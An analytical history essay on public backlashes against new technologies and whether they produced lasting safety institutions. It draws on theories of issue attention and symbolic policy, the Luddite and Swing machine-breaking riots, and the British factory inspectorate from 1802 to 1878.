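# Public backlashes against new technologies and what they achieved for safety

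## What counts as a backlash, and how to tell whether it made anyone safer

A technology backlash is organised or widespread public opposition to a technology, or to the way firms and governments introduce it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in the 1810s, and people have since protested about factory work, motor cars, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and social media. Some campaigns led to inspectors and engineering rules that lasted for generations, while governments crushed others. Still others stopped the technology without making anyone safer, or ended in laws that changed very little.

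The definition applies whether or not the opponents were right. Interviewed in *Demonized inventions* (Onusseit, 2023), the historian of technology Christian Vater separates concern, which he considers legitimate and necessary, from panic. Early railways aroused both. Some people called them the devil's work, and Germans worried about a "railway sickness" blamed on vibration and on speeds of up to 30 kilometres an hour. Most backlashes mix concern and panic, and the mix does not determine the outcome. A well-founded fear can produce nothing, and a muddled one can still produce a competent inspectorate (officials entitled to enter workplaces or plants, check compliance and bring penalties).

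### Four ways a backlash can end

Suppose a town where parcel drones have begun to fall on people, and the residents are angry.

The council might respond by creating a drone office with three engineers, funded by a levy on each flight, who can read crash logs and ground a fleet. This office would be a safety institution, meaning a body or standing procedure with staff, money, access to information and some power to make operators reduce a hazard. The council might instead ban drones from the market square on Sundays, when none flew there, and appoint nobody to enforce the ban. I call a rule like this a symbolic restriction because it responds to public anger but does little to reduce the hazard, whether because nobody enforces it, operators can easily avoid it, or it is aimed at the wrong thing.

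The backlash can also end in repression, where the police arrest the people who have been netting drones and the flights continue, or in blockage, where the flights stop. The council may quietly stop issuing permits, which is a de facto moratorium (a halt that no law declares), or it may vote to end the flights by a set date, which is a phase-out.

Real cases often combine these outcomes or move from one to another. Blockage is the hardest to assess, because whatever replaces the technology may do more harm. If residents get rid of delivery drones, but the parcels then travel in vans that hit more people than the drones did, the town has become more dangerous even though the residents got what they wanted.

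Four questions help to separate a safer town from one that merely feels safer:

1. Does the body have powers and staff? A statute can grant a power that no budget pays anyone to use, so both halves matter.
2. Did it outlive public attention? An office that works only while reporters are watching protects people for a year or two.
3. Did the hazard fall? The right measure is usually a rate, such as injuries per thousand flights, since total injuries can rise in a growing industry that is getting safer.
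4. Would the hazard have fallen anyway? This is the counterfactual: what would probably have happened without the backlash.

A body can do well on the first two questions and badly on the third. In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), the political scientist Murray Edelman gave the example of American utility commissions, which have staff and legal powers and last a long time. He reported economists' conclusion that utility laws typically do little to keep gas and electricity prices low.

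### How long public attention lasts

The second question comes from *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" that American domestic problems tend to pass through. At first the harm exists and is usually at its worst, but few people other than some experts notice. Dramatic events then cause public alarm, along with great confidence that government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a real solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the harm. Cars, for example, cause smog but also help people get around. Some people then get discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, so interest declines and a newer issue takes over. After that, the original problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

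Downs thought only some problems were likely to follow this pattern. These problems hurt a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and don't hold the public's interest for long. Falling delivery drones would qualify, since they hit few people and nearly everyone gets parcels from the service.

Downs's most useful remark for safety is that the institutions and programmes governments create at the peak of public attention "almost always persist" and often have some effect. His theory therefore predicts that legislators will have a short time to act, and that the long-run result will depend on what they establish in that time. Peters and Hogwood (1985) pointed out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* that Downs left the order of events unclear. The public may discover the costs before government acts,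 in which case there may be no new institution to persist, or afterwards, when an agency already has employees and clients who will defend it.

Peters and Hogwood also tested the idea by coding 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. They found that this organisational activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. In the areas they compared, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They also compared the peaks with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the decade after.

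This supports Downs, but not very strongly. The 66 percent figure is based on five policy areas, including defence, where activity peaked during the Second World War. Activity on housing also peaked in the 1940s, and their table shows it was no higher in an average later decade than in the 1930s. More importantly, they counted reorganisations and closures as activity, so the figure measures whether government stayed busy, not whether any hazard fell.

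Their finding about replacement is probably more useful here. After creating many new bodies in a short time, governments typically merge, rename or rebuild them. In commerce, replacements made up 38 percent of all events in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. An office that has disappeared from the organisation chart may still be doing the same work under another name, so anyone asking whether it survived has to check whether its work continued.

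Public support for a cause can also outlast attention to it. *Environment an enduring concern*, published by Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of polling on the environment, Downs's own example. It found that pollution had largely dropped off the lists of "biggest" problems that people volunteered, but support for environmental protection had lasted.

### Protection or reassurance

Edelman had a darker explanation for the quiet that follows a new law. He set it out in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) and developed it in a 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in Econlib's *A must read* (2010). Edelman distinguished an interest in resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols which suggest that someone has suppressed a threat. Small, organised groups with precise information pursue the resources,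 while the large, unorganised public receives the symbols and calms down. Edelman also wrote that the most widely publicised provisions of a regulatory statute tend to have the least effect on who gets what.

Edelman did not think all policy worked like this. People who want a traffic light, for example, know whether they got one. Nor did he think officials were usually lying, and in 1973 he wrote that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. Reassurance can replace protection where the public is anxious and the facts are ambiguous, as when consumers cannot tell which product standards protect them and which exploit them. His account therefore predicts symbolic restrictions mainly for hazards that ordinary people cannot observe. It also predicts that protest will fall after the law passes while the hazard stays the same.

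Downs and Edelman both expect the public to go quiet after a law passes, so telling which of them is right requires other evidence, and measurements of the hazard sometimes provide it. In 1973 Edelman cited the new American laws against air and water pollution as an example of reassurance, because he doubted that there was enough money or will to enforce them. Later evidence contradicted him. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, combined emissions of the six main pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act fell by 48 percent while economic activity grew by 164 percent. A shrinking economy therefore can't explain the drop, though firms might have bought cleaner machinery without the law. The biogeochemist William Schlesinger also credits the clean air and water acts with preventing much toxic contamination (Schlesinger, in *Regulation–a new dirty word*).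 This record suggests that three years after a law passes may be too early to call it symbolic.

Kling's essay called Elizabeth Warren's role in the new American agency for consumer finance symbolic reassurance. One reader asked why, in that case, financial firms were fighting her, and another replied that they might only be pretending to. The first reader's objection is still a good one, since companies seldom spend heavily to defeat a rule that costs them nothing. Industry resistance is some evidence that a proposal has substance, and indifference is a warning sign that it may lack substance.

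Speeches and signing ceremonies are much weaker evidence in either direction. In *Symbolic Policy*, Boussaguet and Faucher argue from European governments' responses to Covid-19 and terrorism that all politicians use symbols, so an effective law may involve as much ceremony as an empty one.

### Disasters, and the people who make use of them

Neither theory explains why the alarm starts when it does. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden accidents or disasters that make citizens and policymakers pay attention to a problem and often press for solutions. He compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that only some disasters change the agenda and fewer change policy.

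The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that many fields are under a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that policy then barely moves for long periods and can shift when the monopoly breaks down. A disaster such as a drone crash in a school playground could turn a question about delivery times, which the council's transport committee had always handled, into one about children's safety, which parents and doctors expect to have a say in.

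If this theory is right, reforms should cluster after visible accidents, and responses to hazards that cause harm slowly or invisibly should take longer. A law passed without a triggering event would count against it. So would a series of terrible accidents that changed nothing, unless something else could explain the lack of reform.

An issue can reach the political agenda and still lose to an organised industry. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups with small individual stakes organise badly. Clean air is a standard example. Melnick observes that each person who breathes it gains a little, while the costs of regulation fall heavily on a relatively small number of companies. But taken strictly, Olson's argument overstates the difficulty. The legal scholar Richard Revesz concluded, as Schroeder reports, that under this logic it is hard to explain why the United States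 has any federal environmental laws.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, offered a way out. In the late 1970s he sent students into regulatory agencies to test the economists' theory of "capture", in which agencies come to serve the firms they regulate, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a summary of the 1980 book that resulted. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains:

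| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits spread over many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Most safety rules belong in the top right cell. The firms that will pay for a rule know who they are and lobby against it, but most of the people it will save don't know they will benefit, because the accident has not happened yet. Wilson argued that such rules need a political entrepreneur, such as a legislator, campaigner or journalist, who takes up the cause of the unorganised and turns diffuse anger into a specific demand. If he is right, strong rules will have such a person behind them, and anger without one will fade or end in a symbolic restriction.

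Cameron, in *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text on interest groups, gives the example of the Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011, who were very angry but never agreed on a programme or a leadership. In his judgement, they had no effect on American policy. Cameron also criticises Wilson's grid because costs and benefits are not fixed, and politics decides who gets them. A council can charge the drone office to the operators or to every taxpayer, for example, and each choice creates different opponents. He prefers to ask which side is organised. But he allows an exception that matters for backlashes: elected politicians may act for an unorganised public if they expect it to punish them at the next election. A strong safety law with no identifiable entrepreneur is therefore possible, though Wilson would find it surprising.

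### Why credit is hard to assign

The fourth question of the test is by far the hardest to answer, because the things the four theories describe tend to happen together. For instance, the American anti-nuclear movement was already about a decade old when the Three Mile Island reactor accident happened in 1979. Elections make the question harder still, since a new government may have its own reasons to regulate or deregulate. Peters and Hogwood distinguished bursts of activity that outside events set off from those that reflect political priorities, citing the contrast between Presidents Carter and Reagan on the environment.

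A technology may also spread slowly for reasons other than the campaign against it. In 1919 opponents of the tractor founded the Horse Association of America, which lobbied officials, bankers and farmers and was soon distributing a million copies of its publications a year. Tractors spread slowly, but the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whom *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* cites, concluded that the Great Depression was the main reason for the delay.

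Several kinds of evidence help show whether a backlash made anyone safer, though none is conclusive alone. One is timing. If drone injuries began to fall a year before the drone office opened, because the manufacturer had changed the battery, the office deserves little of the credit. The backlash might still deserve some if the manufacturer changed the battery for fear of a ban. A second is comparison with similar places that had the technology but not the protest. Records of what legislators and companies thought they were responding to are also useful, though both have reasons to present themselves favorably.

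Any list of past backlashes also favours conflicts that were large, dramatic or long. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* runs from a sixteenth-century coffee ban in Mecca to tractors, vaccines and nuclear power. Complaints that a manufacturer fixed within a month and protests that died out in one town rarely get a name. Famous cases can show how a backlash leads to an inspectorate or fails to, but the share of them that succeeded is a poor guide to how likely the next one is to succeed.

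Hindsight also distorts the record. Helmuth Trischler of the Deutsches Museum in Munich told Onusseit that fears about new technologies often turn out not to have materialised. Accident figures don't show whether a feared accident didn't happen because the fear was groundless or because frightened people insisted on precautions.

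## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The first machine the Luddites attacked, the knitting frame, was about two hundred years old by 1811, though their name now stands for a thoughtless dislike of anything new. The men who broke the frames were stocking makers in and around Nottinghamshire who earned their living with them. They objected to how some hosiers, the merchants who rented out frames and sold the stockings, were using the machines.

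The historian Carl Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that the knitters wanted fair prices for their work, payment in cash instead of goods, and jobs kept for people who had served an apprenticeship. They also wanted hosiers to stop using larger frames to make "cut-ups", which were lower-quality stockings. In February 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold removed wires from the frames and left them in local churches, to be returned when the hosiers changed their practices. The hosiers refused. On 11 March a crowd of knitters complained in Nottingham market place until magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of them reportedly destroyed 60 frames in Arnold.

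The Luddites chose their targets carefully. In November 1811, they broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell despite gunfire that killed one of them. They smashed all the wide frames, which let employers replace men with lower-paid women, but left the standard frames alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

In early 1812 the movement spread north, where the machines themselves were a bigger part of the grievance. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job mechanically. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms, often during food riots and agitation for political reform. All these groups used the name of "General Ludd", an invented leader named after a Ned Lud who was said to have broken stocking frames in Leicester in 1779.

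### Petitions before hammers

Textile workers had already spent years asking Parliament for help, mostly to keep and enforce old laws that reserved skilled work for people who had served an apprenticeship. About 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers formed a society that campaigned to extend those rules to weaving workshops. In 1809 Parliament instead repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, which Griffin considers a pivotal moment. Mass petitions failed, including one that supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. When weavers held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead and thirty people were arrested. A strike then won a 20 percent pay rise, but employers cut wages again when trade slowed in late 1810.

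In 1812, while the frame breaking was still recent, the framework knitters again tried to have their trade regulated by law. Their bill passed the House of Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it. In the 1770s a stockingmakers' association had been strong enough to help elect a sympathetic member of Parliament for Nottingham, but its bill on wages and apprentices also failed. Knitters then destroyed about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, who had given evidence against them.

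The Luddites wanted the state to regulate employers and had fairly precise ideas about how, but the harm they had in mind was lost income and status. If Parliament had met all their demands, the result would have been something like a wages and apprenticeship board, with no reason to check whether a machine was likely to injure anyone.

### Troops and the gallows

The government sent soldiers to Nottingham, and a secret committee of civic officers and leading hosiers raised £2,000 for rewards. Early in 1812 Parliament increased the maximum penalty for frame breaking from fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony) to death. Griffin judges that these measures had little effect at first. Attacks in the Midlands continued into March, and around Leeds most of the frames outside the largest mills were out of action in about a fortnight, destroyed by Luddites or disabled by their owners.

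Large mills were harder to damage. On 12 April soldiers and Luddites exchanged fire at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Croppers then tried to assassinate Cartwright and failed, but they killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 a special court at York sent seventeen men to the gallows, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Griffin attributes the end of organised machine breaking in the clothing trades to brutal repression and to the failure of direct action to do much damage to heavily mechanised factories.

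The knitters won a concession in March 1811, when a public meeting in Nottingham condemned the attacks but resolved to restore the old piece rates. This kept most of the knitters quiet for a while. Later agreements collapsed because some employers ignored them. Hosiers who paid the agreed rates had to compete with others who didn't, and no official was responsible for enforcing the rates.

Earlier machine breakers had sometimes delayed the adoption of new machines. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies (machines that spun several threads at once) out of general use there until the late 1780s. After attacks in Wiltshire in 1802, all but the most determined manufacturers put off using new cloth-finishing machines for several years. A delay that long could matter a lot to a worker in mid-career, but employers were still free to bring in the machines later on whatever terms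 they liked.

### The Swing riots

The largest wave of unrest came from farm labourers. Threshing, or beating grain loose from the husk, had provided up to half their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and farmers often had women and children feed it.

In August 1830 a gang in the Elham Valley in Kent began destroying threshing machines, after warning farmers to stop using them. The maximum sentence was seven years' transportation, but the court gave the machine breakers four days in jail. According to Griffin, workers elsewhere took this as vindication. The unrest spread across southern and eastern England, along with threatening letters signed "Swing", which gave the riots their name. There were more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, attacks on workhouses and demands for higher wages. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters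 attacked 514 threshing machines.

Riots also set off other riots. The economist Toke Aidt, with Gabriel Leon and Max Satchell, estimated that this contagion, mainly through local news, multiplied the effect of underlying social and economic causes by 2.65.

The authorities responded more harshly as the riots moved west. Griffin reports 1,976 criminal cases, which led to 644 prison sentences, 505 transportations and 19 executions. Special courts in five counties passed 227 death sentences but carried out only five.

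### Did the machines cause the riots?

Bad weather, a poor harvest, low wages and news of revolution in France also contributed, so the machines could have been little more than a convenient target. Griffin notes that some districts had used threshing machines for decades before anyone attacked them. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to try to measure how much the machines mattered.

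No list of threshing machines existed, so the data on their locations come from newspaper advertisements and official surveys of agriculture. The advertisements, found by searching 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, usually mentioned a machine because a farm was for sale or to let. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in parishes without one.

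That comparison can mislead in three ways. Farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine, which would make machines look less provocative than they were. Something else, such as harsh landowners, might have led to both more machines and more riots. The records also miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a published advertisement mentioning one.

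Economists deal with problems like these by looking for an "instrument", something that changed how many machines a parish had but affected riots only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth used heavy clay soil. Early threshing machines were only profitable for wheat, which was hard to grow on British clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how angry the labourers were. Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil cut recorded machines by half and riots by about half.

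The method works only if soil affected riots solely through machines. Heavy-soil and light-soil parishes had similar population density, spending on the poor and levels of unrest before 1830, which supports this assumption. But these similarities can't rule out the influence of something specific to 1830, such as a bad harvest that hit wheat-growing parishes hardest.

The estimate using the instrument is very large, at about 6.5 extra riots for each extra machine, when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The plain comparison, with controls for other differences between parishes, gives less than 0.4. Much of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the data. If advertisements caught only about one parish in nine, each recorded machine may stand for roughly nine real ones. By this rough calculation, the estimate falls to around 0.7 riots per machine, which is much easier to believe.

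I find the main claim convincing, though I think machines led to riots only in combination with other hardships. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because their instrumental variable was too weak to use on parts of the sample.

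### What the rioters won

Many farmers raised wages during the riots and cut them again soon afterwards. By 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its agreement. Some landowners began letting small plots to labourers, and the historian Jeremy Burchardt dates the effective start of the allotment movement to those months.

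The Swing rioters had more lasting success against the machines. Farmers who repaired or replaced a threshing machine risked arson, and Griffin reports that in many districts the machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. He calls this arguably Swing's greatest success.

A stronger version of this claim is hard to rely on. Caprettini and Voth (2017) stated in the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, a longer working paper from the same project, that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the areas that rioted. They left this out of the December 2019 draft, which had the same title, and out of the published article, without explaining why in either. They may have needed space, since the working paper ran to 70 pages and the article to 16, or they or their referees may have come to doubt the result. The published work establishes that machines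 caused riots, but not that riots held back invention.

Cheap labour may also explain why even the threshing machine was slow to return. In 1831 the radical journalist William Cobbett argued that threshing by machine was not profitable, and that farmers did better to employ men who would otherwise be doing useless work. Riot districts tended to have plenty of underemployed labourers. A farmer there might have gone back to hand threshing to save money, because he was afraid of fire, or for both reasons.

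Neither wave of machine breaking produced a safety institution, but it would be unfair to count this as a failure, because nobody had asked for one. The rioters were concerned about winter unemployment, and they won a pause of about ten years in the use of machines in some districts, though hundreds of people were transported as punishment. No official body enforced the pause, which lasted as long as farmers were afraid or labour was cheap.

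### The riots and the Reform Act

The riots may have had a larger effect through Parliament. Before 1832 at most three percent of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. Politicians therefore had little reason to fear that angry weavers or farm labourers would vote them out. The Whigs, who formed a government in November 1830 at the height of the riots, wanted moderate reform of this system, which the Tories opposed. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill, and the Whigs won a solid majority.

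Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the idea that an elite will share power if it fears that the alternative is revolution. They mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They checked whether constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards the Whigs and their Radical allies between the elections of 1830 and 1831.

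On the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the national increase in the reformers' share of seats. As a check, Aidt and Franck tested whether the same riots also predicted the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and found that they did not. They also used travel time by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots, as an instrument. The unrest had spread along the roads, so distant constituencies saw less of it for reasons unrelated to their politics. With this instrument, and with another method that matched similar constituencies, the estimated effect was two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase.

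Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes this. He argues that the instrument produces such large estimates because the model ignores that the effect of each additional riot may have differed from the last, and that constituencies may have reacted differently. A tenth riot, for example, might have added little to the alarm that the first one caused. Saiegh concludes that the evidence, properly interpreted, does not support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs.

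His criticism weakens the largest estimates most. The simple estimate doesn't depend on the instrument, and Aidt and Franck calculate that unmeasured differences between constituencies would have to matter two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain it away. But half of the increase may not have been enough to decide the election, and voters in districts with many riots could have chosen the Whigs for reasons other than fear. The riots probably helped reformers somewhat in 1831, but it is unknown whether the bill would have failed without the riots.

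The House of Lords still rejected the reform bill after the 1831 election, and it became law only after a political crisis in May 1832 that brought unrest to the industrial towns. Whig leaders had also favoured limited reform long before protesters burned hayricks in Kent.

Saiegh also has a stake in a rival explanation. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) argues that the Whigs' main aim was to limit the power of the Crown. English elites had long resisted professional police forces because they feared that the monarch would control them. Once elected representatives controlled public spending, taxpayers could safely pay for police, and riots gave property owners a reason to want them. An 1835 law required reformed towns to set up police forces. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, policing took up an average of 23 percent of municipal spending the following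 year.

If this account is right, the unrest contributed to a lasting institution with staff, money and legal powers, but its work included suppressing later riots. The Reform Act gave the vote to better-off householders but not to farm labourers. Any benefit to workers' safety depended on what the new Parliament chose to do, and its first important step, the Factory Act of 1833, was backed by a separate campaign.

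## The campaign for factory laws and the first inspectors, 1830 to 1878

By 1833 Parliament had been passing factory laws for three decades, and mill owners had been ignoring most of them. The first was the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, which covered the pauper children whom parishes sent to work in cotton mills. It banned night work and limited their workday to twelve hours. Owners also had to limewash the mill twice a year, teach the apprentices to read, and have no more than two of them share a bed.

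The Act relied on "visitors", local people whom magistrates appointed to inspect the mills. In *Two steps forward, one step back*, a history of British safety law, the former inspector Eves writes that many of these magistrates owned mills. Some visitors were clergymen who were reluctant to confront the mill owners among their parishioners. By 1819, Innes notes in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates were appointing fewer visitors, visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still did.

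The 1802 Act was therefore a symbolic restriction, though Peel evidently meant it to work. Further Acts in 1819, 1825 and 1831 were no better enforced. Innes argues that the 1802 Act still mattered, because later campaigners could say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions. They only had to argue about how far regulation should go and who should enforce it. Edelman, by contrast, expected symbolic laws to quieten the public.

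### The Ten Hours movement

In the autumn of 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire Tory, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* about "Slavery in Yorkshire". He described children aged seven to fourteen who worked from six in the morning to seven in the evening with one thirty-minute break. Oastler borrowed the language of the campaign against colonial slavery, which was then gaining strength.

A bill to limit children's hours came before Parliament in 1831, and textile workers in Huddersfield and Leeds formed "Short Time Committees" to support it. The Leeds committee collected 10,000 signatures in a week, according to Spartacus Educational's *Short Time Committees*. Parliament passed a weakened version that applied only to cotton mills and had no means of enforcement. The committees then went further and demanded a ten-hour day for everyone under 18. Oastler spent his savings on the campaign, a Bradford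 mill owner named John Wood gave large sums, and some committees paid full-time agents to raise more. By January 1833 there were 26 committees, all but three in Yorkshire and Lancashire.

*Disability and political activism in industrialising Britain, c. 1830–1850* (Turner and Blackie, 2022) describes the movement as a coalition of workers, Tory politicians, doctors, clergy and sympathetic employers. Injured workers were central to it. At York in April 1832, Oastler told a crowd of 12,000 about Joseph Habergam, a 17-year-old who had started in a mill at seven. Within six months his legs were so weak that his brother and sister had to drag him to work. A surgeon at Leeds Infirmary said the hospital was spending so much on leg supports for factory workers that it had begun asking their parishes to contribute.

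The committees also wanted a shorter day for adults. Men could not run the machines without the children who assisted them, so the committees hoped that limiting children's hours would shorten the working day for the whole mill. The Leeds committee said openly that this would create jobs for unemployed men. Like the Luddites, these workers were partly defending their livelihoods, but they had linked their demand to a physical harm and to rules about ages and hours that an official could check.

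Michael Sadler, the movement's leader in the House of Commons, chaired a parliamentary committee in 1832 that interviewed 48 people who had worked in mills as children. Its report shocked the public, but the evidence was slanted, because campaigners had chosen and coached the witnesses. Habergam, one of the witnesses, told the committee that he had met with frequent accidents, and later explained to a royal commission that he had meant hurting his knuckles.

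The royal commission's findings are better evidence, because the commission had no wish to help the campaign. Manufacturers were well represented on it, and workers in Leeds refused to cooperate. It still found that working days were seldom shorter than eleven hours and that there was a case for Parliament to protect children.

The idea of an inspectorate came from outside the Ten Hours movement. Harbor's *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850* traces it to manufacturers who gave evidence to the commission. Two of the commission's members, Edwin Chadwick and Southwood Smith, were followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and favoured central enforcement anyway. The movement opposed the inspectors because it expected them to be the manufacturers' agents.

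Public pressure probably explains why there was a factory law at all in 1833. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, finds that the Whig government was reluctant to act and did so largely because of the Tory reformers and the Short Time Committees. But the part of the law that lasted came from people the campaigners distrusted.

### What the 1833 Act changed

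The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* barred children under nine from textile mills, except silk mills. Over thirty months, it phased in a limit of nine hours a day and 48 hours a week for children under thirteen, who also had to attend school. Young people between thirteen and eighteen could not work at night but could still work twelve hours a day, which disappointed the movement.

According to the clause on inspection, the earlier laws had failed partly because no officer had the special duty of enforcing them. The Act therefore created four inspectors, at a salary of £1,000 a year. They could enter any mill by day or night while it was running, and question anyone inside under oath. They could make rules that bound the owners, order them to keep registers of children's hours, and demand other information. They could also try offenders themselves, as magistrates did. They reported to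 the Home Secretary and met twice a year to keep their practice uniform.

If Eves's total of just over 3,000 mills is right, each inspector had about 750 to cover, mostly on horseback or by carriage. Their assistants, called superintendents, had no right to enter the rooms where manufacturing took place. This looks more like a concession to the owners than an oversight, as Eves calls it, because the Act explicitly excludes those rooms. The Act also had no rules on guarding machinery, and children still crawled under moving looms to clear away waste.

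Cawood shows that all four of the first inspectors owed their posts to political patronage. One campaigner described them as "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant", "a poor aristocrat" and a friend of someone important. The inspectors dined and sometimes stayed with the mill owners they inspected. One superintendent, Daniel Webster, moved between districts under suspicion until an inquiry found him guilty of taking money.

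Leonard Horner, a geologist and former linen merchant, became an inspector through an important friend and served until 1859, mostly in Lancashire. Mill owners who thought him too strict and campaigners who thought him too lenient both demanded his dismissal. Martin concludes in *Leonard Horner* that the Factory Act owed much of its success to his intelligence, honesty and ruthlessness. Patronage had produced a good inspector, though largely by luck.

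### How inspectors' reports led to new laws

The four inspectors could not catch most offenders, but they could find out why the law was failing and publish their findings. One early problem was that few children could prove their age. The Act therefore accepted a surgeon's certificate that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, but parents and employers both had reasons to lie, and some surgeons were careless or dishonest. Robert Rickards, the inspector for Manchester, began accepting certificates only from surgeons he had approved. The other inspectors did the same, and in 1844 Parliament gave inspectors the legal power to appoint surgeons.

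Shifts caused more trouble because young workers' hours could fall anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, and owners scattered them across those fifteen hours in relays. An inspector who found a child at work could not easily tell how long she had been there. In his reports for 1841 and 1842, Horner recommended that children work either in the morning or in the afternoon. The Factory Act of 1844, which Cawood says Horner drafted, adopted this "half-time" system. It generally limited children to six and a half hours of work, with three hours of school, and gave women the same twelve-hour limit as teenagers.

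UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes the 1844 Act as in effect Britain's first health and safety act. Owners had to fence flywheels, water wheels, hoists and the shafts and gears that carried power through the mill. Children, young people and women could no longer clean that gearing while it was driving machines. If an injured worker could not return to work by nine o'clock the next morning, the owner had to report the accident to a surgeon, who investigated the cause and informed the inspector. Inspectors could order an owner to fence a dangerous machine, and the Home Secretary could authorise them to sue for damages on an injured worker's behalf.

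The inspectors lost the power to try cases themselves, which left them dependent on local magistrates. But their assistants, renamed sub-inspectors, could now enter the workrooms.

In 1847 Parliament limited the working day to ten hours, but only for women and young people. A trade depression had already shortened hours in many mills, which made the warnings of ruin less convincing. Employers responded to the law by using more relays, or staggered shifts, so Parliament fixed the start and end of the working day for women and young people in 1850 and for children in 1853. In exchange, employers got a slightly longer day of ten and a half hours.

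### The employers fight back

In a Victorian mill a steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran down from them to the machines. A worker whose clothing caught on a shaft was likely to be maimed or killed. Manchester cotton manufacturers argued that shafts more than seven feet above the floor were safe. In 1854 the inspectors replied in a circular that all shafts needed fencing, citing 128 serious accidents in three years, 35 of them fatal.

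The manufacturers resisted by forming an association, which became national in 1855. Charles Dickens called it "The Association for Mangling Operatives". After a deputation of mill owners complained, Lord Palmerston told the inspectors to suspend their circular, but he then changed his mind and told them to prosecute. Owners in Horner's district petitioned unsuccessfully to have him removed, and the Court of Queen's Bench upheld the inspectors' reading of the law.

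The employers then got Parliament to pass the Factory Act of 1856, which a Lancashire member introduced. It narrowed the duty to fence machinery and sent disputes to arbitration. Eves reports that inspectors became wary of ordering owners to fence shafts, because losing an arbitration could ruin an injured worker's chance of damages. Parliament did not correct this until 1891. Martin describes the inspectors' long campaign for fencing as mainly successful, but that is hard to reconcile with the 1856 Act.

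The scale of the employers' resistance suggests that the fencing rule was a substantial requirement. The episode also fits Wilson's account of safety politics, because the employers organised against fencing when the workers had no comparable movement. The Short Time Committees had lasted only until the 1847 Act. Inspectors, a famous novelist and some members of Parliament spoke for the workers, and their support was enough to save the inspectorate, but they could not save the fencing rule.

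### Beyond the textile mills

Until the 1860s, factory law applied almost entirely to textiles. Parliament added some dangerous trades in 1861 and 1864. In 1867 it extended the law to any manufacturing premises with fifty or more workers and passed a separate Act for smaller workshops.

Parliament repeated the mistake of 1802 by leaving enforcement of the workshop law to local authorities, which were not obliged to enforce it, and many did not. After four years, Parliament gave the job to the factory inspectors. This is about as close as the history comes to an experiment, because similar rules in the same country and decade did much less when nobody had the specific job of enforcing them.

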